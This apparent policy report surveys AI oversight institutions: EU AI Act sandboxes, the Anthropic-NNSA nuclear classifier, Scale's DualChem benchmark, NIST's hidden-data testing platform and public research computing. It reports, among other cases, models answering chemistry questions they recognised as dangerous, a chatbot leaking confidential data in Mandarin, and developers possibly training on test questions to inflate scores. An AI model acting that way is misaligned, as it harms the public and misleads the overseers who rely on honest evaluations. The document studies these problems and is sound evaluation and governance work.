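The EU's budget pays for the AI Office, so the companies have little financial influence over it. Its small staff is a bigger weakness. The consultants' commercial ties were a less direct route for influence, which the Commission could close by refusing to hire firms that also work for model makers.

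Very little of the AI Office's work is public. Regnier gave no details of the discussions with the companies when asked about the break-ins. Members of the Scientific Panel sign declarations of confidentiality, and the Commission is not allowed to disclose business secrets from its proceedings. The Commission can also ask companies which parts of a decision they consider confidential. Some of this secrecy is necessary, but the Commission could name the companies it has questioned and list the topics without revealing anything useful to a competitor or a hacker. For now, most of what outsiders know about the incidents comes from the companies' reports and from journalists.

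Refusing the AI Office is riskier than refusing CAISI or AISI, because the Commission can fine a company for denying access even if its model turns out to be safe. Whether it will do so depends partly on politics. Soares reported that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also American, have reason to hope that the threat makes officials cautious.

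Researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission's leaders before August, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six-month period ends on 2 February 2027, so formal proceedings would only just fall within it if they are delayed until January.

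## Regulatory sandboxes and whether they suit general-purpose models

The AI Act also offers companies gentler supervision than OpenAI and Anthropic now face. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, and officials explain what the law requires as problems come up. The idea comes from British finance. By February 2025, the Datasphere Initiative had counted more than 60 sandboxes for AI, data and technology worldwide, according to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*.

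### One company's route through a sandbox

Suppose a small company builds software that reads a hospital's emergency department notes and suggests which patients doctors should see first. The software runs on a general-purpose model rented from a large developer. The AI Act classes such triage software as high-risk, so the company will have to meet rules on matters such as data quality and human oversight.

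The company applies to its national authority, which must answer within three months and normally doesn't charge small firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 58*. Detailed rules were still in draft in December 2025. Under the European Commission's draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), officials would consider why the company needs help, what regulators could learn, how the public would benefit, and whether the project is innovative and economically viable. The draft would also allow a rejected company to appeal.

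If the authority accepts the company, they agree on a sandbox plan. Under the draft, the plan gives an end date, the legal requirements the project will examine, and any safeguards and procedures for reporting serious incidents.

Testing might begin with old patient notes, which the hospital collected to treat people, not to develop software. The European Commission's *Article 59* allows a sandbox to reuse such data for certain public purposes, including better healthcare, if anonymised or artificial data would not work. The company must keep the notes in an isolated system and delete them afterwards, and the tests must not affect decisions about those patients. Later, the company could try the software in one hospital, where nurses would still make the decisions.

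The trial might show that the software ranks patients too low if they speak little of the local language. Officials would then help the company look for a solution. If nothing works, they can suspend the test or end it permanently, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

At the end of a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the tests and their results. Inspectors and certification bodies must take the report "positively into account", which should speed up certification. But under the draft rules, completing a sandbox does not count as approval or create a presumption that the product complies with the law. A company that follows the EU's official technical standards does get that presumption, so some companies may prefer to skip the sandbox.

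If the company follows the plan and, in good faith, the authority's guidance, it cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act. Privacy or medical regulators cannot fine it under their own laws either, provided they actively supervised the project and gave guidance. But the company stays liable for any harm. If the software puts a woman with a heart attack at the back of the queue, she can still sue, although a small start-up may not be able to pay her much. This division is sensible because it would be unfair to punish a company for following official advice or to leave the patient uncompensated.

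### Later deadlines and a possible EU-level sandbox

Every EU country originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In August 2025, a year before the deadline, only Spain had one, five countries were building theirs and 16 had not announced any plans, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026) moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

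The same law postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company that applies that day might not get an answer until early November 2027, which would leave it about a month to test a stand-alone system before the duties began.

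The AI Office is now allowed to set up its own sandbox but is not required to. The Commission had planned to open one from 2028, but the final text gives no date. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the rules on who could take part. The sandbox would mainly cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts. It would also cover AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

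ChatGPT would seem to qualify for the AI Office's sandbox, since OpenAI makes both the product and the model. A triage company that rents its model from another firm would have to use a national sandbox. The AI Office must give priority to small and medium-sized firms, but this may help very few of them, because few make their own general-purpose models.

Even this sandbox would admit only AI systems, not the models they are built on. The protection from fines for "infringements of this Regulation" probably would not cover a developer's separate duties for the model, because it depends on following a plan, and the plan would be about the system. A developer could argue that the quoted wording is broad enough to include those duties.

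### The evidence from British finance

The best evidence on outcomes comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which set up the first sandbox in 2015. It gives each firm a case officer and lets it try a product on a limited number of customers for six months. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) covers the first five groups of firms, which entered between November 2016 and April 2019. The FCA had accepted 118 of 375 applicants.

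The FCA may have picked firms that were going to do well anyway, so the researchers compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that the FCA had also picked but that entered later. Over the two years after entry, sandbox firms raised 15% more capital, or about $700,000, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. A second comparison, with similar firms that never entered, found almost the same increase in capital raised, 15.1%. Sandbox firms were also more likely to still be operating (75% versus 60%).

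The timing of entry could still distort the result. A firm might enter just as its product becomes ready to sell, or put off fundraising until the FCA accepts it. The researchers found no link between the entry date and the characteristics they could observe, but they acknowledge that entry was not random. The FCA does not publish the names of rejected applicants, so outsiders cannot compare firms that were narrowly accepted with those narrowly rejected.

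The way the gains varied makes a real effect more believable. They were larger for small and young firms, and came especially from foreign and first-time investors, who would have known little about the firms beforehand. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. One would expect these differences if the sandbox mainly helps people understand the rules and reassures investors that a firm is following them.

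But none of this measures safety. Investors want to know whether a firm will make money, and a lending app that misleads its customers can be profitable. The firms might have raised 15% more even if supervision had made their products no safer. Some investors may treat admission to the sandbox as official approval, which would help weak products as well as good ones. The study's other measures, survival and patents, have the same limitation.

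Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to assess the effects on consumers. To measure them, researchers would need to compare sandbox firms with similar firms outside the sandbox on customer losses, customer complaints and later penalties. An equivalent study of AI would count accidents or discriminatory decisions. The OECD lists the difficulty of measuring impact among the main problems of AI sandboxes.

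### What Spain has published

Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 and admitted 12 high-risk AI systems. That December, the Spanish AI supervision agency, AESIA, published introductory and technical guides based on what it had learned. The guides turn the AI Act's requirements into practical steps that companies outside the sandbox can also use.

The guides are evidence that the officials learned something about applying the law, but not that the 12 systems became safer or that other companies' systems will. Twelve systems are also too few for much of a statistical comparison, especially if they are used for very different tasks.

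### Waiving rules instead of supervising compliance

The AI Act's sandboxes protect companies from fines, but the rules still apply. Two proposals from late 2025 would go further and lift some rules. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September. It would let AI companies ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or change federal regulations for two years, with renewals for up to ten years in total. Britain's government proposed its AI Growth Lab a month later. The Lab would suspend or adjust particular rules during supervised trials in areas such as healthcare and transport.

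Suppose aviation rules require a licensed mechanic to sign off every repair. A sandbox like the EU's could help a company design AI that makes the mechanic's work easier, while a waiver could let the AI sign off some repairs alone. Regulators could then learn whether they still need the rule, which they can't learn from a trial under it. But if the rule exists to prevent a rare disaster, two years without one would be weak evidence that the rule is unnecessary.

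The proposals also differ in who makes the final decision. Under the SANDBOX Act, the agency that wrote a rule would review the company's request, but the White House office could overrule a refusal. Kratsios heads that office, so the White House would have influence over individual product decisions, similar to the influence it already has over CAISI. The British plan relies more on supervision. Participants would be licensed and could be fined for breaking the conditions. The British government also said basic protections, such as those for consumers and workers, would stay in force.

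Neither proposal was in operation at the start of 2026. The SANDBOX Act was before a Senate committee, and the British government was collecting views on the Growth Lab until early January. The government would probably need new powers to suspend requirements that Parliament has set in law.

EU countries have become more open to waivers too. On 4 December 2026 they agreed on common principles for all kinds of sandboxes, which can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The Commission had proposed a non-binding recommendation on the subject in September. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls that proposal "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification".

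Waivers would change little for frontier models, because the United States and Britain have hardly any national rules on the models themselves. The two proposals would matter mainly for AI products in heavily regulated fields such as medicine and aviation.

### One product or thousands of uses

A sandbox works best for a product with a defined job. Officials can count how often triage software ranks an urgent patient too low, and they can limit the damage by keeping the trial to one hospital. With a general-purpose model, officials would have to decide which of its thousands of uses to test. A model that excels at triage may also help someone write malicious software, which a hospital trial would not reveal.

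A sandbox's boundary is also harder to enforce for a general-purpose model. A bank can keep a trial small by limiting how many customers get the product, but a supervised trial of a frontier model may itself be dangerous, since the break-in at Hugging Face began during a test.

A company can legally enter a sandbox while it is still developing and training its system, but it has little need of protection from fines at that stage because the AI Act largely exempts research before release. The process may also be too slow for frontier developers, since a company that waits three months for an answer and several more for the tests may have a newer model by the time it gets its exit report.

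Few regulators could supervise a sandbox for frontier-level AI. Participants in an OECD workshop in November 2025 asked how public institutions could build the expertise to do so, and the OECD lists this as an open question.

The case for sandboxes is much stronger for products built on general-purpose models than for the models themselves. Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, in a chapter of UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), argues that older safety rules assume engineers can fully specify a system and map its risks, whereas the meaning of an AI system's output depends on where people use it. If he is right, some problems will appear only in a trial of a particular product.

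In Singapore's pilot, 17 organisations that use AI worked with 16 specialised testing firms to test applications such as chatbots and document summarisers. One chatbot handled English questions safely but leaked confidential information when asked in Mandarin. If several products built on the same model leaked in the same way, regulators would have reason to question the model's maker.

A sandbox could also clarify who is responsible for what. The triage company has to prove that its software is safe, but it may know almost nothing about the model it rents. The AI Act requires the company and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the developer will provide. In a sandbox, officials could see whether the triage company gets enough in practice. They could also work out what should happen when the developer updates the model, since the exit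 report would describe the old version.

National authorities must report each year on what they learn, including any recommendations for changing the Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that a law designed for constant experimentation gives people less stable rules. That is a fair objection to frequent changes, but it would be worse if regulators learned nothing from their trials. Governments can reasonably use sandboxes to learn about products, as long as nobody treats them as a substitute for testing the models.

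### Favouritism towards admitted firms

A firm in a sandbox gets expert advice, some protection from fines and perhaps a better chance with investors, while a rejected competitor gets none of these. The FCA turned down more than two-thirds of applicants in the period that Cornelli and colleagues studied, so a lot depended on how well officials chose. In the EU, the draft's economic viability criterion could favour the firms that need help least.

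Sandboxes may also benefit those outside the admitted firms. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found "positive externalities" from the British sandbox, meaning it also helped others. Spain's guides are a simpler way to share the benefits. If an authority publishes all the general advice it gives, admitted firms have less of an advantage.

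Officials may also become attached to the projects they choose. Once they have spent months helping a company, a failure would reflect badly on them and their authority. The AI Act adds to this pressure by directing them to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". A company could take advantage of this attachment, even though it does not amount to regulatory capture.

Marcelin warns that companies might also choose less strict sandboxes, because some countries will have better-resourced authorities than others. Participation in any national sandbox must have the same legal effects across the EU, which makes a lenient one more attractive. Common rules would help, and the EU could have officials from a second country review some exit reports.

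### Who controls a sandbox

The company and the authority agree on access in the sandbox plan, and under the draft rules officials could ask for more information later. This gives officials a stronger position than CAISI or AISI has. But when a small company rents its model from another company, both it and the authority may be unable to inspect the model. The model's maker, which has the most important information, may not be in the sandbox.

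Governments pay for most of the sandbox work. The draft lets authorities charge larger companies fees in proportion to the costs, which should not make an authority very dependent on those companies unless it comes to rely on the fees to pay its staff. Authorities are more likely to be short of public money and experts, as the AI Office is.

The rules on publication are weak. An exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree, and even the Commission needs the company's consent to read it. A company can therefore publicize only its good results. Authorities must publish at least part of their annual reports, which have to cover incidents and lessons learned but need not describe each project in detail.

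A company faces no penalty for staying out of a sandbox. It must still comply with the law, without the extra help, and a regulator can still fine it. Voluntary participation is therefore less of a problem than it is at CAISI or AISI. But the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so protection from fines under those rules does not benefit companies yet.

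## Tests that agencies and companies build together

Officials in a sandbox can count the mistakes that triage software makes, but judging whether a chatbot is helping someone build a nuclear weapon is much harder. The people who know what a bomb-maker would need to ask work for governments, and secrecy laws stop them from sharing most of what they know. The chatbot's maker has its users' conversations but must protect their privacy. Neither side can write a good test alone, so an AI company and an American agency wrote one together.

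### A filter for questions about nuclear weapons

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. One aim was to find safe ways to use Anthropic's Claude models in top-secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude in a secure environment to see whether it would reveal anything dangerous, and then the two organisations started to build a defence.

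The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish work on a weapon from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones.

The two sides then had to check the classifier without using secret documents or real users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 artificial prompts.

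The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Its only errors were missed weapons prompts. These made up 5.2% of the weapons prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts were about weapons. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to measure false alarms well. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 harmless prompt in 100 would have a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80.

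Even a low false-alarm rate matters a great deal in real use because so few people ask about building weapons. If the classifier read a million conversations and 100 were about building a weapon, it would catch about 95 of them. If it also flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, more than ten for each real case it caught. At 1 in 100, it would raise about 10,000. The true false-alarm rate across all of Claude's traffic is probably lower, since most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear subjects, but the test could not show how much lower.

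When Anthropic applied the classifier to a share of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that events in the Middle East had prompted. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. In Anthropic's one example of a success in real use, the classifier caught deliberately alarming prompts from some of the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. This example is less convincing, because someone working for a real weapons programme would presumably word their questions more carefully.

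The project still produced a filter that neither side had before. Anthropic could have built one from textbooks, but it would have had to guess which innocent-looking questions matter, which the NNSA knew, though it had no chatbot to protect. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association for frontier AI companies, so that others could build similar filters with the NNSA.

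### DualChem

Chemistry raises a similar problem, because the same advice on purifying a compound can help a student or a poisoner. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark called DualChem. It was the first benchmark from Scale's February 2025 research agreement with CAISI.

The government chose chemistry as the subject of Scale's benchmark, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISI and other government specialists helped decide what the benchmark should cover and how to categorize its questions. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, then wrote 600 questions about laboratory work, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Scale tested about 30 models on the questions, which it kept private.

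Scale did not say in its announcement who paid. American law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and equipment to this kind of agreement but not pay its partner, so Scale probably covered its own costs.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the average model answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best models about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry got about 32% right on their own and about 48% with a model's help, which is close to what the average model scored alone. They may mostly have copied the model's answers, in which case a better model would help them more. But answering questions correctly is much easier than making a dangerous chemical, which also takes materials and equipment.

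Scale also found that models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. The chemists wrote the questions so that an honest student might ask any of them, so a model that refused them all would be useless to students. A more worrying result is that the models did not refuse more often when they rated the risk high and the benefit low. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that she would expect them to. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was also agreed only weakly with those of experts.

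CAISI can use DualChem to find models with poor judgement about chemistry, but the test does not show how often a model should refuse. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of government relations, said the government should interpret the results and make the policy decisions.

### NIST's platform for hidden data

A NIST testing division separate from CAISI launched its own platform, AITE (Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation), in July 2026. The platform keeps those who supply the test data apart from those who supply the models.

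Suppose a research hospital wants to know which model is best at checking genetic data, but cannot publish its records. The hospital gives NIST the records and describes the task. Companies and universities submit models, and NIST runs them all on the same data and scores them in the same way. The hospital learns how good the models are without running the test itself, and the developers learn how they compare with their rivals. The developers never see the records, so they cannot train on them.

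NIST's road map (2026) describes the agency as a neutral third party. NIST started with three tests and plans to have hundreds. In one test, models help control quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. Another uses images of genetic variants, and in the third, models try to spot emergencies in public-safety pictures. The tests range from 641 to 10,000 trials, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*, which lists results from only one example model, an open one released in autumn 2025.

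None of these tests measures a dangerous ability, and NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's results may not apply to other data and tasks. NIST treats the data and models it receives as "controlled unclassified information", a government category for sensitive material that is not secret, so the platform could not hold classified questions about weapons. A similar system on a classified network could, and the NSA already has a secret hacking benchmark that might suit it.

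NIST holds the test data and supplies the equipment, so a developer has little opportunity to tamper with a test. The weak point is that the organisation supplying the data also proposes the task. A firm that sells software for reading genetic data could propose a task at which its own model excels, then submit that model. The road map does not specify whether an organisation may both propose a task and submit a model for it.

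### Why two institutes get different scores

Testers can get different results from the same questions. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. An institute that gives it one attempt will report a 20% success rate. Another that gives it ten attempts and counts the task as done if any attempt works will report about 89%. Both figures are right, but a minister who saw only the figures might think the institutes had tested different models.

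The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that includes AISI and the EU's AI Office, has held joint exercises to deal with such differences. The first two took place in San Francisco in November 2024 and Paris in February 2025. The network published the results of the third in July 2025 for a meeting in Vancouver.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led one half, which tested whether agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud. AISI led the other half, on cyberattacks. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Members also contributed knowledge of different languages, which matters because an agent that is safe in one language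 may be unsafe in another.

The members wanted to improve their methods as well as to score the agents. They found that small changes in a test's design could change the results a lot. This affects every score in the field, and a company could, without lying, choose the settings that make its model look safest. If several institutes fix the number of attempts, the tools and the instructions beforehand, neither the company nor a friendly agency can choose them afterwards. Common software such as AISI's Inspect makes this easier. CAISI and AISI have since worked in a smaller group, jointly assessing the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026.

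### When a company helps to write its own test

A company that helps write a test knows what is in it. The company gains from a high score if the test measures something customers want, and from a low score if it measures a danger, so it has a reason to train its model on the questions. For example, it could train the model to refuse 600 particular chemistry questions, but the model might still answer other questions that would help a poisoner.

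A company can more easily influence what the test covers, and it doesn't need to cheat to do so. Its engineers might say that one scenario is unrealistic and that another would be too hard to score. They may be right each time, but the finished test may still cover mostly what their model handles well. Google and Microsoft argued openly in this way when they asked the drafters of the EU code to make discrimination an optional risk.

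Companies can also try to influence who does the testing. In 2023, some researchers on safety teams at AI companies suggested that the companies should mostly test their models' abilities themselves and that application makers should take most of the responsibility for testing for misuse. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) remarked in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* that people could see this as a "not-so-subtle attempt" to spare the companies the consequences.

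Anthropic built the nuclear classifier and generated the prompts that tested it. The NNSA checked the labels, which guards against mislabelled prompts but not against prompts that are too easy. Anthropic wrote that its artificial prompts were clear examples and that real conversations were "more complex and surprising". It also adjusted the classifier between rounds of testing and did not say whether the published figures came from fresh prompts. If they did not, the figures are probably too high. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and it volunteered the information about false alarms.

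The conflict is less direct with DualChem, because Scale does not make a leading chatbot itself, but it earns money from companies that do. In a press release, Scale AI (2024) advertised its "deep partnership with every major model builder" and named Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those that trusted it. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale. Scale therefore has reasons to avoid embarrassing its customers and its largest shareholder. It might also sell a developer training material that resembles the test. There is no public evidence that Scale has done either, but CAISI could reduce the worry by having someone else rerun part of the benchmark.

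Scale also wants more government work. Fenkell said the company could build such tests "over and over again" for any subject the government cares about. That interest could make Scale reluctant to tell an agency that a requested test is not worth building.

### Held-back questions and more authors

The simplest remedy is to hide some of the questions from the company. Suppose an agency and a company write 600 questions together, and the agency then has 200 of them rewritten and doesn't show the company the new versions. If the model gets 50% right on the 400 old questions and 48% on the new ones, the difference could easily be due to chance. A drop of more than about eight percentage points probably isn't, and would suggest that the company had trained on the old questions or that the new ones were harder. In a test of dangerous abilities, the agency would instead check whether the model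 did suspiciously badly on the questions the company had seen.

Fenkell gave a similar reason for hiding all of DualChem. Models "overfit" to widely known tests, meaning they learn the particular questions instead of the skill. But sending a question to a model on a company's own servers reveals it to that company. If Scale tested closed models through their makers' ordinary interfaces, as outsiders usually do, those companies already have the questions. They may have promised not to train on customers' inputs, but CAISI would find that hard to check. A platform like NIST's avoids the problem if the developer hands over the model itself, but makers of the most valuable models may refuse.

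Even well-protected test questions become less useful over time. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method from school exams that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many tasks in these benchmarks now provide little information. Recent models have improved most on the hard tasks, which researchers also think matter most for real risks. An agency that depends on a company to write its tests will therefore have to keep going back to the company for new ones.

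Having several authors also helps, especially if their interests differ, because a company that tries to steer a test towards its own strengths will meet objections from its rivals. The members of the international network don't sell models, so they have no products to protect. CAISI has tried the broadest version of this by letting anyone object. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for public comments on CAISI's draft guide to measuring how much a model helps its user. Public comment is inexpensive, although large companies have more staff to write comments than universities do.

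Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed something more permanent, an international consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators that would coordinate tests for risks to whole societies. They listed six outside evaluators active in September 2023 and complained that those working with the leading companies looked only at the most extreme risks. They also worried about a race to the bottom and about evaluators keeping useful knowledge to themselves.

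One argument for a consortium is that it reduces the number of relationships needed. If 5 developers, 10 evaluators and 5 regulators each dealt separately with everyone in the other two groups, they would need 125 relationships, compared with 20 if they all worked through a consortium.

A consortium could also decide who tests which model, so that developers could not pick a lenient evaluator. But the developers would be members, and although they would disagree about tests that favour one of them, they would all oppose tests that embarrass them all. The outside evaluators would need enough votes to outvote them on those tests. The consortium would be worth having if the developers supplied models and technical advice while others chose what to test.

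### Access, money and the right to stay silent

In the nuclear project, the NNSA and Anthropic each controlled something the other needed. No private firm can sell Anthropic the NNSA's knowledge of weapons, which puts the NNSA in a stronger position than CAISI or AISI, whose useful advice companies could partly buy elsewhere. But Anthropic controls the classifier and the conversations, so the NNSA has to rely on the company's account of how well the classifier works in practice. On NIST's platform, a developer decides whether to submit a model, and NIST then runs the test.

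Anthropic mentions no payment in either direction in its account of the nuclear project. But it hopes to expand its work with the Department of Energy, using Claude to search fifty years of the department's research, and it cites the nuclear classifier as a past project. If the department wants Claude for its scientists, it has a reason to be pleased with Claude's safeguards. The NNSA's weapons specialists work for the same department, though they may not care whether its scientists get Claude.

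NIST has the best rule on publication. It posts the results for every model submitted to its platform, with the name of the organisation that submitted it, so a developer cannot hide a bad score. The agreement that made Scale AI the American institute's first outside evaluator in 2025 is much weaker. Scale and the institute would develop the criteria together, according to FedScoop, but Scale said developers could take the tests and choose whether to share the results with the institute. If ten developers took a test and the three that failed withheld their results, the institute would see only the seven passes.

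Companies can refuse to take part in any of these projects without penalty. No American law requires an AI company to have a nuclear filter, and the NNSA cannot make a company read the list.

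## Research computers shared by governments and companies

A shared test can show what a finished model does. Researchers often have to repeat a company's experiments to find out why the model does it, or whether the company's safety method works, and this takes far more computing power than running the test.

Suppose a company reports that a new training method makes its models lie to users half as often. Outsiders can cheaply check how often the finished model lies by asking it thousands of questions. But the model may lie less for some other reason, such as better training data. To test whether the method is responsible, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in the method, and repeat this several times in case the first result was luck. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) put the cost of one frontier training run at $10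 million to $100 million, more than academics can afford. University researchers therefore use smaller models, and a company can dismiss an unwelcome result by saying it does not apply to larger ones.

Government agencies without large computers have the same problem. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, argue that a few companies now control both the leading models and the computers needed to build an alternative. They recommend that governments provide public computing power, especially for open models, which researchers can study without asking the maker.

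### The American pilot

In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). President Biden had ordered the pilot three months earlier. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* lists ten other agencies and 25 outside partners, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

The agencies mostly contributed resources they already had. NSF offered time on computers it supports, such as Delta, Frontera and Bridges-2, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The Department of Energy extended the use of Summit, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and the Department of Agriculture supplied its census of American farms.

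Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, promised $30 million in technology over two years, according to its *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. Microsoft gave $20 million in credits for researchers to rent its computers, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI. Cerebras, another chipmaker, offered time on its AI supercomputers and help from its engineers. NSF's launch announcement didn't list a value for what OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute.

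Researchers apply through a common portal, so they do not have to ask a donor directly. NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects in May 2024, according to CDO Magazine (2024). The pilot later took applications every month and offered a start-up track with an answer in two weeks. Its first priorities were safe and trustworthy AI, healthcare, and the sustainability of the environment and infrastructure, but NSF did not announce a fixed share for safety.

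The pilot had supported nearly 600 projects after two years, according to Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation*. NSF has since reported more than 800 projects and thousands of researchers and students. Split equally among those projects, the Nvidia and Microsoft contributions would come to about $62,500 per project. The projects also used public computers, so the true average was higher. Support on that scale can pay for testing a model or fine-tuning a small one, but not for training one close to the frontier.

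The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making NAIRR permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead a new operations centre, which will run the portal, train users and coordinate the suppliers. NSF had advertised a single award of $35 million for this work, according to NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The centre gives NAIRR a permanent staff, but the computers will still come from agencies and companies. In its announcement of the centre, NSF discusses scientific discovery and training at length but does not mention AI safety.

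### British supercomputers and a Californian plan

Britain's equivalent, the AI Research Resource, depends less on gifts because the government pays for the computers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. Another, Dawn, is in Cambridge. When the government founded AISI in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the computers.

That is the closest any of these programmes comes to guaranteeing a share for safety research. Ministers could still change the priorities, and they have to keep buying new chips as the old ones become outdated. But if Nvidia dislikes what AISI finds using a chip the government has already bought, it cannot take the chip back.

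California has so far only legislated for a public computer. Its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safe and equitable AI. The design is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it. The law would also let the University of California accept private donations for CalCompute, which could make the cluster as dependent on companies as NAIRR is.

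### The Genesis Mission

The largest American programme began on 24 November 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build a shared platform for AI in science. Under the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the platform combines supercomputers at the department's national laboratories with commercial cloud computing, government data, AI models and robotic laboratories. The government wants it to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

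Within a month, 24 organisations had signed memoranda of understanding, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, the five companies whose models CAISI tests by agreement. The department asked that anything the organisations make for Genesis be "architecture-agnostic", so that it does not tie scientists to one company's chips.

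The department then formed a consortium, which by July 2026 included 41 companies, non-profits and foundations and all 17 national laboratories, according to the Department of Energy (2026). These partners had promised more than $800 million in computing, model access, expertise and cash. That month, more than 15 federal agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

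In October, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission. Nvidia committed $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Anthropic and Google also contributed.

The mission had 297 projects by then, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One will simulate a fusion device, and another will use AI to design microchips that can survive in space. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reports that the department received more than 5,000 proposals, so it accepted fewer than 6%. It is too early to tell whether the projects will speed up science. Some of the money may not be new. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock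 One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says that Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

Safety research is not guaranteed a share of any of this, and the president's order does not reserve computing for it. The Department of Energy's first list of scientific challenges, in *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, had 26 entries, and its current list, in *Genesis Mission*, has 33. None of the titles on either list is about making AI safe. The closest is "Software Understanding for National Security". According to IFP, a think tank, the first list came largely from projects that the national laboratories already had, which may partly explain why safety is missing from the titles.

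A safety project could still qualify under another heading, for example by studying the mistakes an AI agent makes when it runs a robotic laboratory. But in a $293 million funding round, large teams had to include a private-sector partner. That requirement makes sense for designing microchips, but it is awkward for a team that wants to investigate AI companies, because the team would first have to find a company willing to join.

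### How small the shared resources are

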